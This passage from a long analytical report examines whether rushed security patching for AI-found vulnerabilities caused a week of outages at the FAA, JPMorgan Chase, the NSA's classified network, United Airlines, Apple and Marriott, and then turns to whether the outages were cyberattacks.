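The ground stop clearly meets the first of the four conditions for the patching claim, because a deliberate change set off the failure. But the change was an upgrade, not a patch. Nothing in the FAA's reported questions and answers, L3Harris's two statements or the reported testimony to Congress links the work to a vulnerability.

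The detail that most suggests a security patch comes from CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026), which cited sources who said that an "update to the network" had caused a reboot and a crash. Security patches often require a restart. But "update" could also describe the installation of a new router, and the later accounts from named officials describe an installation without mentioning a reboot.

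CNN's source mentioned patches only as the remedy. Investigators believed that changes to the routers' software would prevent the failure from happening again. Bedford told the House subcommittee that the FAA had "learned about a vulnerability in the system", by which he seems to have meant a weak point in the network's design rather than a previously discovered security flaw.

The overlooked setting might still count as a vulnerability in the strict sense, since an attacker who controlled such a device could perhaps have started the flood on purpose. The FAA found no indication that anyone had. Even if it does count, the outage revealed the flaw and the fix came afterwards, which is the reverse of the order in the patching claim.

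Security could have been one reason for replacing the old routers, because manufacturers eventually stop patching equipment that old. But the programme was far too advanced by November to be a response to the autumn's wave of AI-found flaws. L3Harris had already moved thousands of sites and connections to fibre. The reason it gave was that the copper lines were "increasingly unsupportable".

L3Harris would also have had good reason to mention an urgent security fix if there had been one, because a government demand to fix a dangerous flaw quickly would be a better excuse than an incompatibility that years of testing had missed. Confidentiality might limit what the company could disclose, but Clayton acknowledged in general terms that patching had played a part at the NSA, which is more secretive than the FAA.

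Haste is the only other part of the patching claim that has some support here. The technician continued an installation that was going wrong, and the FAA had reportedly dropped a review to speed up maintenance. If haste contributed to the ground stop, the pressure came from the campaign to modernise air traffic control, and there is no sign that anyone was rushing to fix a newly discovered flaw.

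## The JPMorgan Chase outage

On Monday, November 16, three days after the ground stop, customers of JPMorgan Chase began losing access to online banking. JPMorgan is the largest US bank by assets and serves the public under the name Chase. It restored normal service that evening and blamed a software bug, but it has not released anything like Microsoft's post-incident report. The public evidence consists of a few short statements from the bank, thousands of customer complaints, and remarks by politicians and a rival's chief executive.

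### Monday's failures

Complaints began in the morning and rose quickly around midday. Inquisitr's *Chase works to fix online banking issue as reports pass 3,400* (2026) reported more than 3,400 complaints soon after 10 a.m. It cited the San Francisco Chronicle, so the time is probably Pacific, or 1 p.m. Eastern. Gioino (2026), in *Days after Microsoft and the FAA went dark*, reported nearly 4,500 complaints on Downdetector shortly after 1:30 p.m. Eastern and more than 20,000 by 2:22 p.m. But Dina (2026), in *Chase blames a software bug for Monday’s US online banking outages*, relayed a peak of nearly 5,000 at around 2 p.m. The 20,000 figure is probably a running total, and the 5,000 figure the number of complaints in a short interval.

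At first, most people complained that they couldn't log in to the website. In a later breakdown relayed by Dina, 52% of the Chase complaints were about balances and transactions, 21% about web log-ins and 17% about transfers. Some customers may have got back into their accounts but found that little worked. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) quoted a message that some customers received: "Some services aren't available. We're working on them."

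The outage also affected other companies' apps. Plaid, which connects bank accounts to budgeting, investing and payment apps, told Gioino that its own network was working but that it was having problems connecting to Chase accounts.

JPMorgan promised to fix the outage by the end of the day and seems to have done so. Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions* reported that the bank had confirmed transactions were back to normal by Monday evening. The disruption lasted hours, but JPMorgan has not given exact start and end times.

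### Whether customers could reach their money

JPMorgan said in its statements that day that "customers still have access to their accounts and funds", but many customers disagreed. Dina reported that some wrote on social media that they couldn't use their ATM cards or finish transactions in branches. *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage* (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026) described complaints about withdrawing money. An early version of Bussewitz and Sweet's article included a photograph of a woman trying unsuccessfully to use a drive-up Chase ATM in Irving, Texas.

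These reports don't show how common the problem was. An ATM can fail for reasons unrelated to a wider outage, and people who got their cash as usual had no reason to post about it. But JPMorgan's support account on X had told one customer that the bank was working on "an issue with online banking" and asked them to try again later. According to Gioino, the bank also said the outage had spread to some branches.

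JPMorgan may have meant that its records of customers' money were intact and that most people could still use their funds in some way, such as by card. That could well be true, and it would matter a lot to anyone worried about losing their savings, but it would not help a customer who needed cash from an ATM that wasn't working.

### Seven names on the tracker

By early afternoon, Downdetector had recorded a jump in complaints about six banks and the payment service Zelle, but JPMorgan's spokesman, Joe Evangelisti, called the outage a Chase-only issue. The table compares the complaints with press accounts of each company's own systems. A dash means those accounts give no figure or no explanation.

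| Service | Complaints around 2 p.m. Eastern | Condition of its own systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chase | Nearly 5,000 | Software bug |
| Bank of America | About 2,000 | No problems with its own services |
| Wells Fargo | About 1,000 | Bank did not confirm an outage |
| U.S. Bank | About 1,000 | Not directly affected, but some Zelle payments were at risk of delay |
| Capital One | — | — |
| Truist | — | — |
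| Zelle | — | Network fully operational |

Bank of America, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank together drew about 4,000 complaints, nearly as many as Chase, although none of the three confirmed a fault. The way banks pay each other explains many of those 4,000 complaints.

Zelle lets people send money to each other almost instantly. Its operator, Early Warning Services, belongs to a group of large banks that includes JPMorgan. Suppose a U.S. Bank customer uses Zelle to send $50 to a friend at Chase. In simplified form, U.S. Bank checks that the customer has the money, sets it aside and sends Chase a request over the network to credit the friend's account. Chase has to find the account, check that it can accept the payment and reply. If the reply takes ten minutes instead of a second, U.S. Bank's app shows the payment as pending, or it times out and displays an error.

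The customer sees the error in U.S. Bank's app and may well blame U.S. Bank. Likewise, when a tenant at Chase can't send the rent, a landlord at Wells Fargo sees only that no money has arrived. A single stuck payment can therefore cause complaints about two banks and Zelle, even though only one of the three is at fault. Veiga (2026), in *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*, gave the same explanation for the delays at Bank of America and Citigroup.

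But slow payments can't explain every complaint. Inquisitr reported that customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank also had trouble logging in and checking balances, and neither should normally require a reply from Chase. Some of these people may have had an ordinary login problem and reported it because they had heard about bank outages. Worried customers all checking their balances at once can also slow down a website that is working properly. Wells Fargo could have had a smaller fault of its own, and Gioino wrote that it was unclear whether Wells Fargo's and Chase's problems shared a cause.

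Downdetector can't resolve this because it counts complaints, not confirmed outages. It is a useful early warning, since customers often notice a failure before the company admits it. But people choose which company to name in a complaint, usually without knowing where the fault is. News coverage then prompts more people to check the site and add complaints. The totals are also a poor guide to how many customers had trouble, because most people with a problem never report it there.

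The patching claim is more plausible if several banks failed than if only one did. If three or four large banks had broken down within hours of each other, a common cause would be likely, and a patch they had all rushed to install would be a good candidate. A breakdown at one bank that slowed its payments with the others would not require a common cause. The evidence from Monday favours a single failure, but reports of several failures still spread. Two days later, Forlini wrote that Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan had all suffered outages that week.

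### "A software bug in an on-premise hardware system"

JPMorgan's explanation became more specific during the day. Its support staff mentioned a problem with online banking, and a spokesperson then told Gioino about "a technical issue". By about 5 p.m. Eastern, the bank was blaming "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system".

JPMorgan says a software bug caused the outage. If so, the outage did not start with a power cut, a severed cable or a worn-out part. The bug could be new or decades old, and it could have come from the bank's own programmers or from a supplier. JPMorgan has not disclosed when the bug was introduced or what triggered it.

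"On-premise" equipment is on the bank's own sites rather than in the data centres of a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power over the internet. This makes a cloud failure an unlikely cause. Gioino also noted that no bank had linked its problems to Microsoft's outage. The supplier of the faulty equipment could still be responsible, since banks buy most of their hardware, and much of the software on it, from other companies.

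JPMorgan's description of a software bug in a hardware system is odd. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Says Software Fault No Longer Delays Transactions* (2026) took it to mean software running on the bank's own hardware, which could be almost any program the bank uses. JPMorgan may have meant something narrower, such as firmware, the software that manufacturers build into devices like disk storage units and network switches. A fault in a shared storage unit or switch could disrupt log-ins, balances and branch transactions at the same time, as happened on Monday. Manufacturers also patch firmware to fix vulnerabilities. But the firmware explanation is a guess based on two words in a press statement. The number of systems is also uncertain, because Evangelisti mentioned one "system" and the bank's post on X mentioned "systems".

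The bank also denied that the problem was "cyber-related". Evangelisti was categorical, while the post on X was slightly more cautious, citing "no evidence" of a connection. Both statements most likely meant that nobody had attacked the bank. Taken literally, they would also rule out a security patch as the cause, but a spokesman answering questions about hackers probably wasn't thinking of patches.

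The broadest denial is in Veiga's article, which reports that JPMorgan stressed the incident was isolated and had nothing to do with anything except a bug. That is a reporter's paraphrase, and it doesn't rule out a bug in a patch. "Isolated" is harder to reconcile with the patching claim, which connects the outage to others that week. But the bank could have meant only that its systems failed independently of everyone else's, which would be true even if several organisations had each installed a different bad patch.

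Evangelisti's remark that this was "not a systemic issue" doesn't help identify the cause. In banking, a systemic problem is one that threatens the whole financial system. He was reassuring the public that other banks would notice delays only in their transactions with Chase.

### What regulators and politicians added

Banking regulators contacted lenders after the outage, and Treasury officials made inquiries, according to unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The regulators wanted to know whether the banks had contained the problem and whether a cyberattack had caused it. JPMorgan could have answered both questions without mentioning patches, and no regulator has publicly explained the bug.

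Representative Maxine Waters, the top Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, urged banks to "promptly inform the public about what went wrong" and to give a timeline of the disruption. The committee's Democrats published her request on the day of the outage in a press release, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Responds to Reports of Technical Disruptions* (2026). JPMorgan's brief statements gave much less information than she requested.

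Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, came closer to naming a cause. His office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026), released on November 17, mentions banks among the organisations hit and says the evidence so far points to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems". Warner called this assessment preliminary and gave no technical findings, as IANS reported in *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026).

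A spokesperson for his team went further the next day, telling Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA's outage and to the "banking outages". This is the most direct public statement linking patching to JPMorgan's failure, but it is weak evidence. The spokesperson, whom Forlini did not name, does not seem to have identified a particular patch, and the plural "outages" suggests that the information was about banks in general. Warner's office may have been repeating what bank executives were reportedly telling members of Congress in private, in which case the statement doesn't independently confirm the patching claim.

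On November 24, Betz reported the remark by Brian Moynihan, the head of Bank of America. Moynihan is in a good position to know how much patching banks were doing. Bank chiefs had met to discuss AI risk in April 2026, and his bank had hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model, on top of 3,000 internal staff, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cited. But he doesn't run JPMorgan, and knowing that banks were patching heavily doesn't mean he knew what broke there. He also had some reason to favour this explanation, because it makes glitches look like a side effect of protecting customers' money.

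Summaries of Betz's article word his claim differently. One attributes the glitches to "AI cyber upgrades" and another to "AI cybersecurity patching". Both phrases appear to refer to security work, but only the second clearly refers to patches.

### Whether both explanations could be true

JPMorgan's public explanation, a software bug, is consistent with the patching claim because patches are software and can contain bugs. If engineers had installed a security patch over the weekend and a mistake in it had slowed the bank's systems on Monday, "a software bug" and "a bad patch" would both describe the cause accurately. Both explanations could also be true if a sound patch exposed an older bug, for instance by requiring a machine to restart or changing how it handled its work.

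JPMorgan's explanation fits an outage unrelated to patching just as well. The bug could have come with an upgrade or a new feature, or it could have sat unnoticed for years. A failure on a Monday could result from a change made over the weekend, when banks often change their systems, or from an old bug triggered by Monday's heavy traffic after two quieter days.

An outage at Chase also does not need an unusual explanation. Gioino recalled that the bank's online banking was down for more than a day in 2010, long before AI models were finding vulnerabilities in large numbers. Chief executive Jamie Dimon apologised publicly, and the bank offered to refund late fees to customers who had missed payments.

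The patching claim is harder to rule out at JPMorgan than at Microsoft or the FAA, mostly because JPMorgan has disclosed so little. Microsoft's defect dated from July, and the FAA's contractor was replacing old equipment. The remarks from Moynihan and Warner's office make it reasonable to suspect a security patch at JPMorgan, but they don't establish that the bank had installed one shortly before the outage. The case that a patch was rushed or fixed an AI-found flaw is weaker still, because no one has publicly identified a patch whose origin or testing outsiders could check.

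## The outage of the NSA's classified network

On the morning of Tuesday, November 17, the day after JPMorgan's outage, CNN reported that NSANet was down. The NSA has published only three sentences about the failure, but the evidence that a security patch was involved is stronger than for the outages at Microsoft, the FAA or JPMorgan. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said on television that patching was to blame, and several unnamed people have supported his account.

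Tens of thousands of NSA employees sign in to NSANet each morning, but outsiders can't tell when it fails. Customers' complaints quickly exposed the problems at Microsoft and Chase, while news of this outage had to come from people with inside knowledge. *Highly classified US national security communications network goes down, sources say* (Bertrand, 2026) cited six of them. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reported that a defence official then confirmed the failure anonymously to the Associated Press.

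The Jerusalem Post's *NSA's highly classified internal communications network shuts down* quotes Beth Sanner, a former senior US intelligence official, as saying that "outside our current context, this probably would not be reported". If she is right, NSANet may have failed before without the public hearing about it, and this failure is counted among the November outages partly because reporters were already looking for them.

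### Three days of disruption

CNN's sources described the network as down, but Matishak (2026), in *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*, cited a person who said it was still providing intermittent service. The accounts may differ because employees who could not sign in would call the network down, even if colleagues who had signed in earlier were still working.

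Managers at the agency's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, staggered arrivals on Tuesday so that fewer people would sign in at once. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that managers had closed the campus to most employees by evening. Late that night they told non-essential staff to come in at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, then moved the time to the afternoon.

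By Wednesday the network was working, one source said, but managers kept staggering arrivals because signing in strained it more than anything else. Each time someone signs in, a network typically has to check the person's identity, look up what they may see and connect them to the services they use. After an outage, thousands of people try to sign in at once. Microsoft's engineers had a similar problem the week before, when waiting traffic overwhelmed their servers after every restart.

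The agency told its workforce in a recorded message on Friday morning that it was operating under "normal conditions, with exceptions", Matishak reported. Some facilities were still opening late for non-essential staff. *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gave a similar account that day.

The outage is usually said to have lasted three days, from Tuesday to Thursday. But one of Matishak's sources said that NSANet had been unstable for weeks and that employees were frustrated with it, so the trouble may have started much earlier.

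### What kept working

The NSA wrote that its "mission-critical capabilities remain fully operational" and credited its backup systems. The outage had interrupted office work at NSA Georgia, but two unnamed people told Matishak that it had not harmed the facility's intelligence work on the Middle East or the agency's support for President Trump's trip to Asia. Backup centres around the country were expected to keep collecting foreign communications. Slashdot's *Highly Classified NSA Network Goes Down* (2026) quotes CNN's report that intelligence sharing with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had continued as normal.

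Nobody outside the government can check these assurances, and they cover less than they seem to. An agency can keep intercepting communications and sending urgent warnings while much of its headquarters staff waits at home, able to do little classified work. The NSA probably lost a good deal of ordinary work that week, even if its most important operations never stopped.

### The agency's explanation

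The NSA attributed the trouble to "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". This statement alone neither confirms nor rules out the patching claim. Maintenance can mean replacing disks, moving data or installing patches, and the word "during" indicates when the failure happened but not what caused it.

Other people gave details that the agency had left out. Within hours, an unnamed person told The Wall Street Journal that the agency had been installing a patch, The Jerusalem Post reported. Clayton named PHP, the programming language, the same day, and one of Matishak's sources said on Wednesday that he was right. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* also cited multiple sources who traced the outage to patching PHP vulnerabilities.

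These people may all have been repeating one internal explanation, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. But Clayton spoke on the record and was specific. Officials had an obvious reason to blame a bad patch rather than a cyberattack, but much less reason to blame a patch rather than something like a broken disk.

The words "scheduled" and "routine" are harder to reconcile with an emergency, because they normally mean that the agency had planned the work in advance and did such work regularly. The trouble also seems to have begun before most staff arrived on Tuesday, which suggests that engineers were working overnight, the usual time for planned changes.

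The two words don't rule out haste, however. A press office can call almost any planned work routine, and engineers can schedule a job as little as a day ahead. They can also rush through too many patches in a regular maintenance window.

### How a PHP patch could stop an internal network

Organisations use PHP for both public and internal websites, such as staff directories and document libraries. When someone opens a page, a program on the server called an interpreter runs the PHP code. To patch PHP itself, engineers replace the interpreter and restart the services that use it. A single patch can therefore affect every PHP site on a server, including sites whose code hasn't changed for years.

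Clayton gave no technical details about why some systems failed to restart after patching, but this can happen in several ways. An add-on built for the old interpreter may not load in the new one. A site that depends on another service may fail if it starts before that service is ready. Engineers often discover such problems only when they restart machines that have been running for months.

The most disruptive possibility is that the NSA was running a version of PHP so old that PHP's developers no longer released fixes for it. To get the fix, engineers would then have had to move to a newer version, which might lack functions that the agency's older programs relied on. That would have been much riskier than a small correction to the existing version, and it would make the age of the NSA's software part of the cause.

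### Why a separate network still needs patches

Sanner described NSANet as "firewalled". A firewall blocks traffic that doesn't meet set rules. Networks for highly classified information usually go further and have no ordinary connection to the public internet.

This separation makes some attacks much harder. An outsider can't easily flood such a network with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers (a DDoS attack) or scan it for servers with a known flaw. A security expert explained in Associated Press' *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026) that an attacker could in theory have used the PHP flaws disclosed in October to control a public web server without a password. To use the same flaws against a separate network, the attacker would first have to get inside it.

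Attackers can reach a classified network indirectly, as in 2008, when an infected USB drive spread malicious software to classified US military networks. Insiders already have access. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied a large number of secret documents from the agency's systems and gave them to journalists in 2013. Intelligence agencies normally let employees see only what their work requires, but someone who takes control of a server through a vulnerability may be able to get around those limits. The NSA therefore has good reason to patch flaws even when no outsider can reach them directly.

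Separation also slows patching. An ordinary office computer can download its own updates, but staff have to bring each patch into an isolated network, check it and distribute it. Updates can pile up, and engineers may then have to install many at once.

Separation matters to the patching claim mainly because it makes patching less urgent. A bank with a vulnerable public website may have only hours before someone attacks it. The NSA faced a smaller immediate risk on NSANet and could probably have taken more time to test patches.

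### The October flaws and the question of haste

An AI model probably helped find the flaws that the NSA was patching, but nobody has publicly confirmed this. On October 21, the NSA (2026) published an advisory recommending critical patches for PHP. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI* that US agencies told organisations to install the latest version immediately or take their systems offline. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had played a key role in identifying the problem.

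NSANet's failure became public 27 days later. The NSA is unlikely to have ignored its own advice, so the October patches are the obvious candidates for what its engineers were installing. But PHP's developers release fixes regularly, so the engineers could have been installing a different set and might have finished the October patches weeks before. On November 18, Matishak wrote that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the vulnerability, and he did not answer the question in his report two days later.

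The evidence for haste is weaker. If the NSA was installing the October patches, it took almost four weeks to do what it had told others to do at once. That would be slow for a public website, but it could still be too little time to properly test everything on a large classified network with many old internal programs.

NSANet had reportedly been unstable for weeks before it failed, but the report gives no start date. If the instability began after October 21, hurried patching might have caused it. If it began earlier, the network was already in poor condition, and even a carefully installed patch might have brought it down.

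### The failure of January 2000

The NSA had a network failure of similar length long before AI models were finding vulnerabilities. In January 2000, the agency's computers were down for three days. The NSA could still collect communications, but its headquarters could not process them.

The agency eventually blamed the earlier outage on a software anomaly and problems with its infrastructure, according to Matishak. Recovery took thousands of hours of work and reportedly cost $1.5 million. That outage seems more serious than the one in 2026, although the NSA has disclosed much less about the recent one.

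The 2000 outage shows that the agency's systems can fail for days without a surge of patches, but it is only weak evidence against patching as the cause in 2026, because this time a senior official has blamed a patch. Officials also blamed a scheduled update for a smaller outage in 2013, when the NSA's public website went offline and some hackers claimed to have flooded it with traffic.

### What remains secret

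The Senate and House intelligence committees, which oversee the NSA mostly behind closed doors, may know more. The Washington Sun account that Stanciuc relayed, in which the NSA privately blamed rushed fixes to AI-found flaws, rests on three unnamed people. On November 18, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer asked the administration to set up a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the idea that the outages were "business as usual". He wanted its findings sent to Congress by December 1.

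The NSA's public list of press releases, the latest dated December 2, includes none about the outage. The agency has not disclosed which systems failed to restart, how its engineers had tested the patches, who chose the date for the work, or what the vulnerabilities were. Identifying the vulnerabilities would probably show whether an AI model had found them, and it might reveal little more about the network because Clayton has already named PHP.

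## The outages at United Airlines, Apple and Marriott

United Airlines, Apple and Marriott had the rest of the week's outages, and each company has explained its failure in only a sentence or two. United's began on the afternoon of Monday, November 16, about two hours after complaints about Chase peaked. Apple and Marriott both had outages on Tuesday, the day the NSA's outage became public. Only Apple has said that a change to its own systems caused its outage.

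### United's missing weights

Pilots need a plane's final weight before they can take off. Performance software, often on a cockpit tablet, uses it to check that the plane can take off safely from the available runway in the current weather. ABC News' *1.5-hour-long system outage forces United Airlines to delay departing flights* (2026), an Associated Press report, explained that the weight includes fuel, baggage, cargo and passengers. Pilots once did the sums with pencil and paper and radioed in the results. Computers now calculate the figures and load them into the plane's systems, so a computer failure on the ground can keep a working plane at its gate.

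*‘Widespread System Outage’ Snarls United Flights* (Ewing, 2026) reconstructed the afternoon from aviation radio recordings. At about 4:02 p.m. Eastern, a United crew in Denver reported trouble getting its final weights. At O'Hare airport in Chicago, the system for requesting a pushback, in which a tug moves the plane away from the gate, also failed. At Newark, the outage disrupted how ramp crews learned of gate changes. An O'Hare ramp controller said the failure was "preventing us from closing out flights", meaning staff could not complete the final steps before departure.

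The pilots' union told its members that crew messaging had also failed, according to ABC News' *United Airlines briefly has 'systemwide' disruption to departing flights* (2026). Pilots followed guidance from airport staff on whether to stay at the gate. One pilot in Houston asked the tower for permission to remain at the gate until the system was working.

United fixed the problem at roughly 5:40 p.m., about an hour and 40 minutes after the first radio reports. Some crews at O'Hare and Los Angeles received their weights earlier, between 4:40 and 5:09 p.m., but at 5:11 an O'Hare controller cancelled the pushback of a plane that had already waited about 20 minutes.

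United has not said how many passengers the outage affected. Radio recordings mention at least 30 flights at 12 airports. *United Airlines System Outage Delays Flights Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reported that FlightAware, a flight-tracking website, had counted 645 delayed United flights and 25 cancellations by 6:50 p.m. Some of those delays had other causes, since airlines were still recovering from Friday's ground stop and more than 5,000 flights nationwide were late that afternoon. At 150 passengers a flight, the 30 flights would have carried about 4,500 people and the 645 about 97,000. The number affected is probably between the two. Tangermann's description of "countless" delayed and cancelled flights makes the outage sound worse than it was.

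### The system that United has not named

Weight calculations, crew messages, pushback requests and gate changes are different tasks that failed together, which suggests a fault in something they all depend on. One candidate is Unimatic, a United system that stores flight information and feeds it to other programs, including those that calculate weight and balance. A Unimatic outage in August 2025 lasted for hours and delayed more than 1,000 flights. When the Associated Press asked whether Unimatic had failed again, United said it had no further information.

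The messaging system is another candidate. United's computers may have calculated the weights correctly but been unable to send them to the crews.

The failure was probably in United's own systems and not in a network that many airlines share. United Express flights, which regional airlines operate for the company, were not affected, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the outage was separate from the FAA's. But an airline's own systems can depend on outside suppliers. In October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, left some United and Delta customers unable to check in or find their reservations, CoStar reported.

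United called the cause a "technology issue" and said there was "no indication" it was related to cybersecurity. A "technology issue" could be a problem with a security patch, a worn-out disk or almost anything else. The statement about cybersecurity, like JPMorgan's denial, probably refers only to an attack. Nobody known to have inside knowledge of the system has publicly said a patch was involved.

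The time of day is weak evidence against a patch as the cause. The trouble began at about 3 p.m. in Chicago, where United is based, and an airline would not normally choose a Monday afternoon to work on a system that most of its departures need. But an urgent patch might not have been able to wait until night, and a delayed effect from a weekend change is as possible here as at JPMorgan.

### Apple's day of failed sign-ins

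Apple's status page showed full outages of the App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare, the company's repair and support plan. The page noted that customers could not buy AppleCare coverage. Users also had problems signing in to iCloud, which stores customers' files, photos and email. Status Is Down's *Apple restores services after internal update disrupts App Store and iCloud access* (2026) added that iCloud's email and web apps had run slowly or been unavailable.

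Complaints about Apple's services were rising before noon Eastern. By 4:45 p.m. Apple had fixed iCloud sign-in and AppleCare, but two services that companies and schools use to manage their Apple devices still had problems. At about 5:46 p.m. Apple confirmed that everything was working. The disruption lasted nearly six hours or longer, though some services came back much sooner.

Thousands of people complained to Downdetector, according to CBS News' *Apple says some services remain disrupted after outages caused by internal update* (2026), but Apple has not said how many customers had problems. Technopolis News' *iCloud, App Store and Apple Music go down* (2026) reported that Apple's status page described the sign-in trouble as affecting "all users", which probably means the fault was not confined to one region or group of accounts. People who were already signed in may have noticed nothing,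 while some Reddit users said they couldn't activate a new iPhone.

It is less certain that Apple Pay failed. Downdetector recorded a jump in complaints about it, and Tangermann wrote that it "went down", but EconoTimes' *Apple Says Internal Update Disrupted App Store, iCloud Services* (2026) cited an early-afternoon check of Apple's status page, which did not list an Apple Pay outage. These accounts could both be right, because a payment in a shop relies mainly on card details already stored on the phone and can succeed when some of Apple's servers are down. Adding a new card requires those servers, and a customer who failed to add one would reasonably blame Apple Pay.

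### What "an internal update" could mean

Apple said that "an internal update caused some outages this morning" and that there had been no cyberattack. If this explanation is accurate, a deliberate change set off the outage, which meets the first of the four conditions for the patching claim. Apple has disclosed more than United or Marriott, but "an internal update" could mean at least three kinds of work.

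The update could have been a security patch. If engineers patch a known vulnerability in software used by the servers that check customers' passwords, the new version may handle some requests differently and cause sign-ins to fail.

A new feature could also have caused the outage. For example, code for a new way to display subscriptions in the App Store might request more information than the account system can supply.

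Or engineers could have changed a setting rather than the code. Large services keep long lists of settings that determine which servers handle which requests. One wrong entry can send millions of sign-ins to machines that are not ready for them.

Customers would see the same error message in all three cases, and Apple could truthfully call any of the changes an internal update. Even knowing the type of change would not always show whether it was a security fix, because engineers sometimes close a security hole by changing a setting, and they also put security fixes and new features into the same release. The patching claim depends on why Apple made the change, and the company hasn't said.

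The purpose of an internal update is harder for outsiders to check. When Apple updates the software on phones and computers, it normally lists the vulnerabilities it has fixed and credits the people who found them. Outsiders can also compare the old software with the new. Apple usually publishes no such list for updates to its own servers, and outsiders have no copy of the software to examine.

Apple's update may have been a security patch, but without more information that is not the obvious explanation, because large online services constantly change their software and settings for many reasons. There is also little evidence that the update was rushed, since Apple has not said which component failed or how it tested the update. No one with knowledge of Apple's systems has publicly said that the change was a patch, or that it fixed a flaw found by AI.

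### Marriott's sign-in problem

Complaints about Marriott began around 9:17 a.m. Eastern on Tuesday, before most of the reports about Apple. Customers could not sign in or complete bookings on the website or in the app for Marriott Bonvoy, the company's loyalty programme. Ata reported that some also had trouble opening the details of existing reservations.

Marriott confirmed only part of this. An early version of an Associated Press article, ABC News' *Apple joins a parade of technology hiccups in recent days* (2026), mentioned problems with reservations and check-ins, based on posts by Reddit users. A later version under the same title (Ott, 2026) included Marriott's statement that it had "resolved a technical issue" with sign-in on the website and app, and no longer mentioned check-ins.

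Both descriptions could be accurate if the fault was in a shared account system. Customers who use points or member rates need to sign in before they can book, so a sign-in failure would stop many bookings. Trouble at the front desk would require a wider fault, perhaps in software that hotel staff also use. The Reddit posts are the only evidence of front-desk trouble, and they don't show how many hotels had problems.

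The Bonvoy app can unlock doors at many Marriott hotels, so some guests who could not sign in may have needed a plastic card from reception. This is a guess, because news reports on the outage do not mention room keys, and there is no sign that the outage locked people out of their rooms.

The later article is dated 5:01 p.m. Eastern, so the outage lasted less than eight hours and possibly much less. Downdetector received hundreds of complaints, compared with thousands for Apple and Chase. Marriott has more than 10,200 properties with about 1.8 million rooms, but its size is a poor guide to how many guests tried to sign in that morning.

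"A technical issue" is even less informative than "an internal update", because it doesn't indicate that anyone had changed anything. A security patch could still have caused the outage. Marriott's statement that its review had found no sign of a cybersecurity problem doesn't rule out a patch either, if the company meant an attack.

Marriott was also in the middle of a large upgrade. It has told investors that it is spending several years replacing its property-management, reservations and loyalty platforms and moving hotels to cloud-based systems. Guests use these systems to sign in and book, so a mistake in the upgrade could have caused the reported problems without any security patch. But nobody has publicly linked the upgrade to the outage, and nobody with knowledge of Marriott's systems has said that the company was installing a patch.

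### How the three became part of the patching claim

Clayton was referring to the NSA when he spoke of systems failing to restart, but he also offered a broader explanation for the week's failures. Tucker and Toropin reported that he told CNBC on November 17, "Many people are patching their systems." He said such failures happen when organisations take old systems down to patch and upgrade them, then bring them back up.

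Clayton's quoted remarks give an official's view of a general pattern, which includes upgrades as well as patches. They do not name United, Apple or Marriott. He spoke on the day of the Apple and Marriott outages, so he may have known little or nothing about either. Senator Mark Warner's statement about patching did not name the three companies either.

Tangermann included the Apple and United outages among those blamed on AI, but gave no evidence about what caused either one and did not mention Marriott.

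### Whether they would have been news in an ordinary week

United's outage would probably have received some national coverage in any week, as its August 2025 outage did, because passengers notice quickly when a large airline stops sending out planes. But the 2025 outage lasted longer and delayed more flights, and a 100-minute problem with 25 cancellations might have disappeared from the news by the next morning. The two outages seem to be unrelated. *United Airlines says it's experiencing a "widespread system outage"* (CBS News, 2026) and *United Airlines Experiences Temporary System Outage* (Lee, 2026) both mentioned the ground stop.

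Apple's outage would have been news in any week, because the company has so many customers that even a short failure of the App Store gets reported. This one affected several services for much of a working day. Apple had a longer outage in March 2015, when the App Store and iTunes Store were down for about eleven hours. Apple blamed that outage on an internal error in the system that translates website names into numeric addresses.

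Marriott is the doubtful case. The travel blog Point Me to the Plane described an earlier failure in which a manager said that all the company's reservation systems were down or working only sporadically, so customers could not book by phone either. A discussion called *Marriott.com website* on FlyerTalk, a forum for frequent travellers, has more than 400 posts about bugs and outages. One customer guessed that a central server that checks accounts had gone down and caused other systems to fail. Neither site gives the length of these earlier outages. November's outage drew only hundreds of complaints, and it would probably also have been discussed only on travel sites if reporters had not been looking for more failures that week.

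## Whether the outages were cyberattacks, and what the Trump administration said

Reporters were looking for more failures that week partly because many people suspected an attack. Every company that addressed the question denied that it had been attacked, as did senior members of the Trump administration, and no public evidence contradicts them. But the case against an attack is much stronger for some outages than for others, because some denials come with a detailed technical account and others are a single sentence from a press office.

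### Why people suspected an attack

Seven well-known organisations had outages in six days, and a single attacker is easier to imagine than seven separate mishaps. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin seems to have suspected one at first. "I don't believe in coincidences until I'm proven wrong," he said on Fox News on November 15, adding that he was now being proved wrong, according to *Trump Goon Serves Up Dizzying Word Salad on Flight Chaos* (Francis, 2026).

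In late October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. In the same weeks, attackers planted code that steals card details on the websites of 178 organisations. These crimes showed that intruders could get into large organisations, but both were thefts, and thieves usually have no reason to cause an outage. Card-stealing code, for example, works only while the website is running and its owner suspects nothing.

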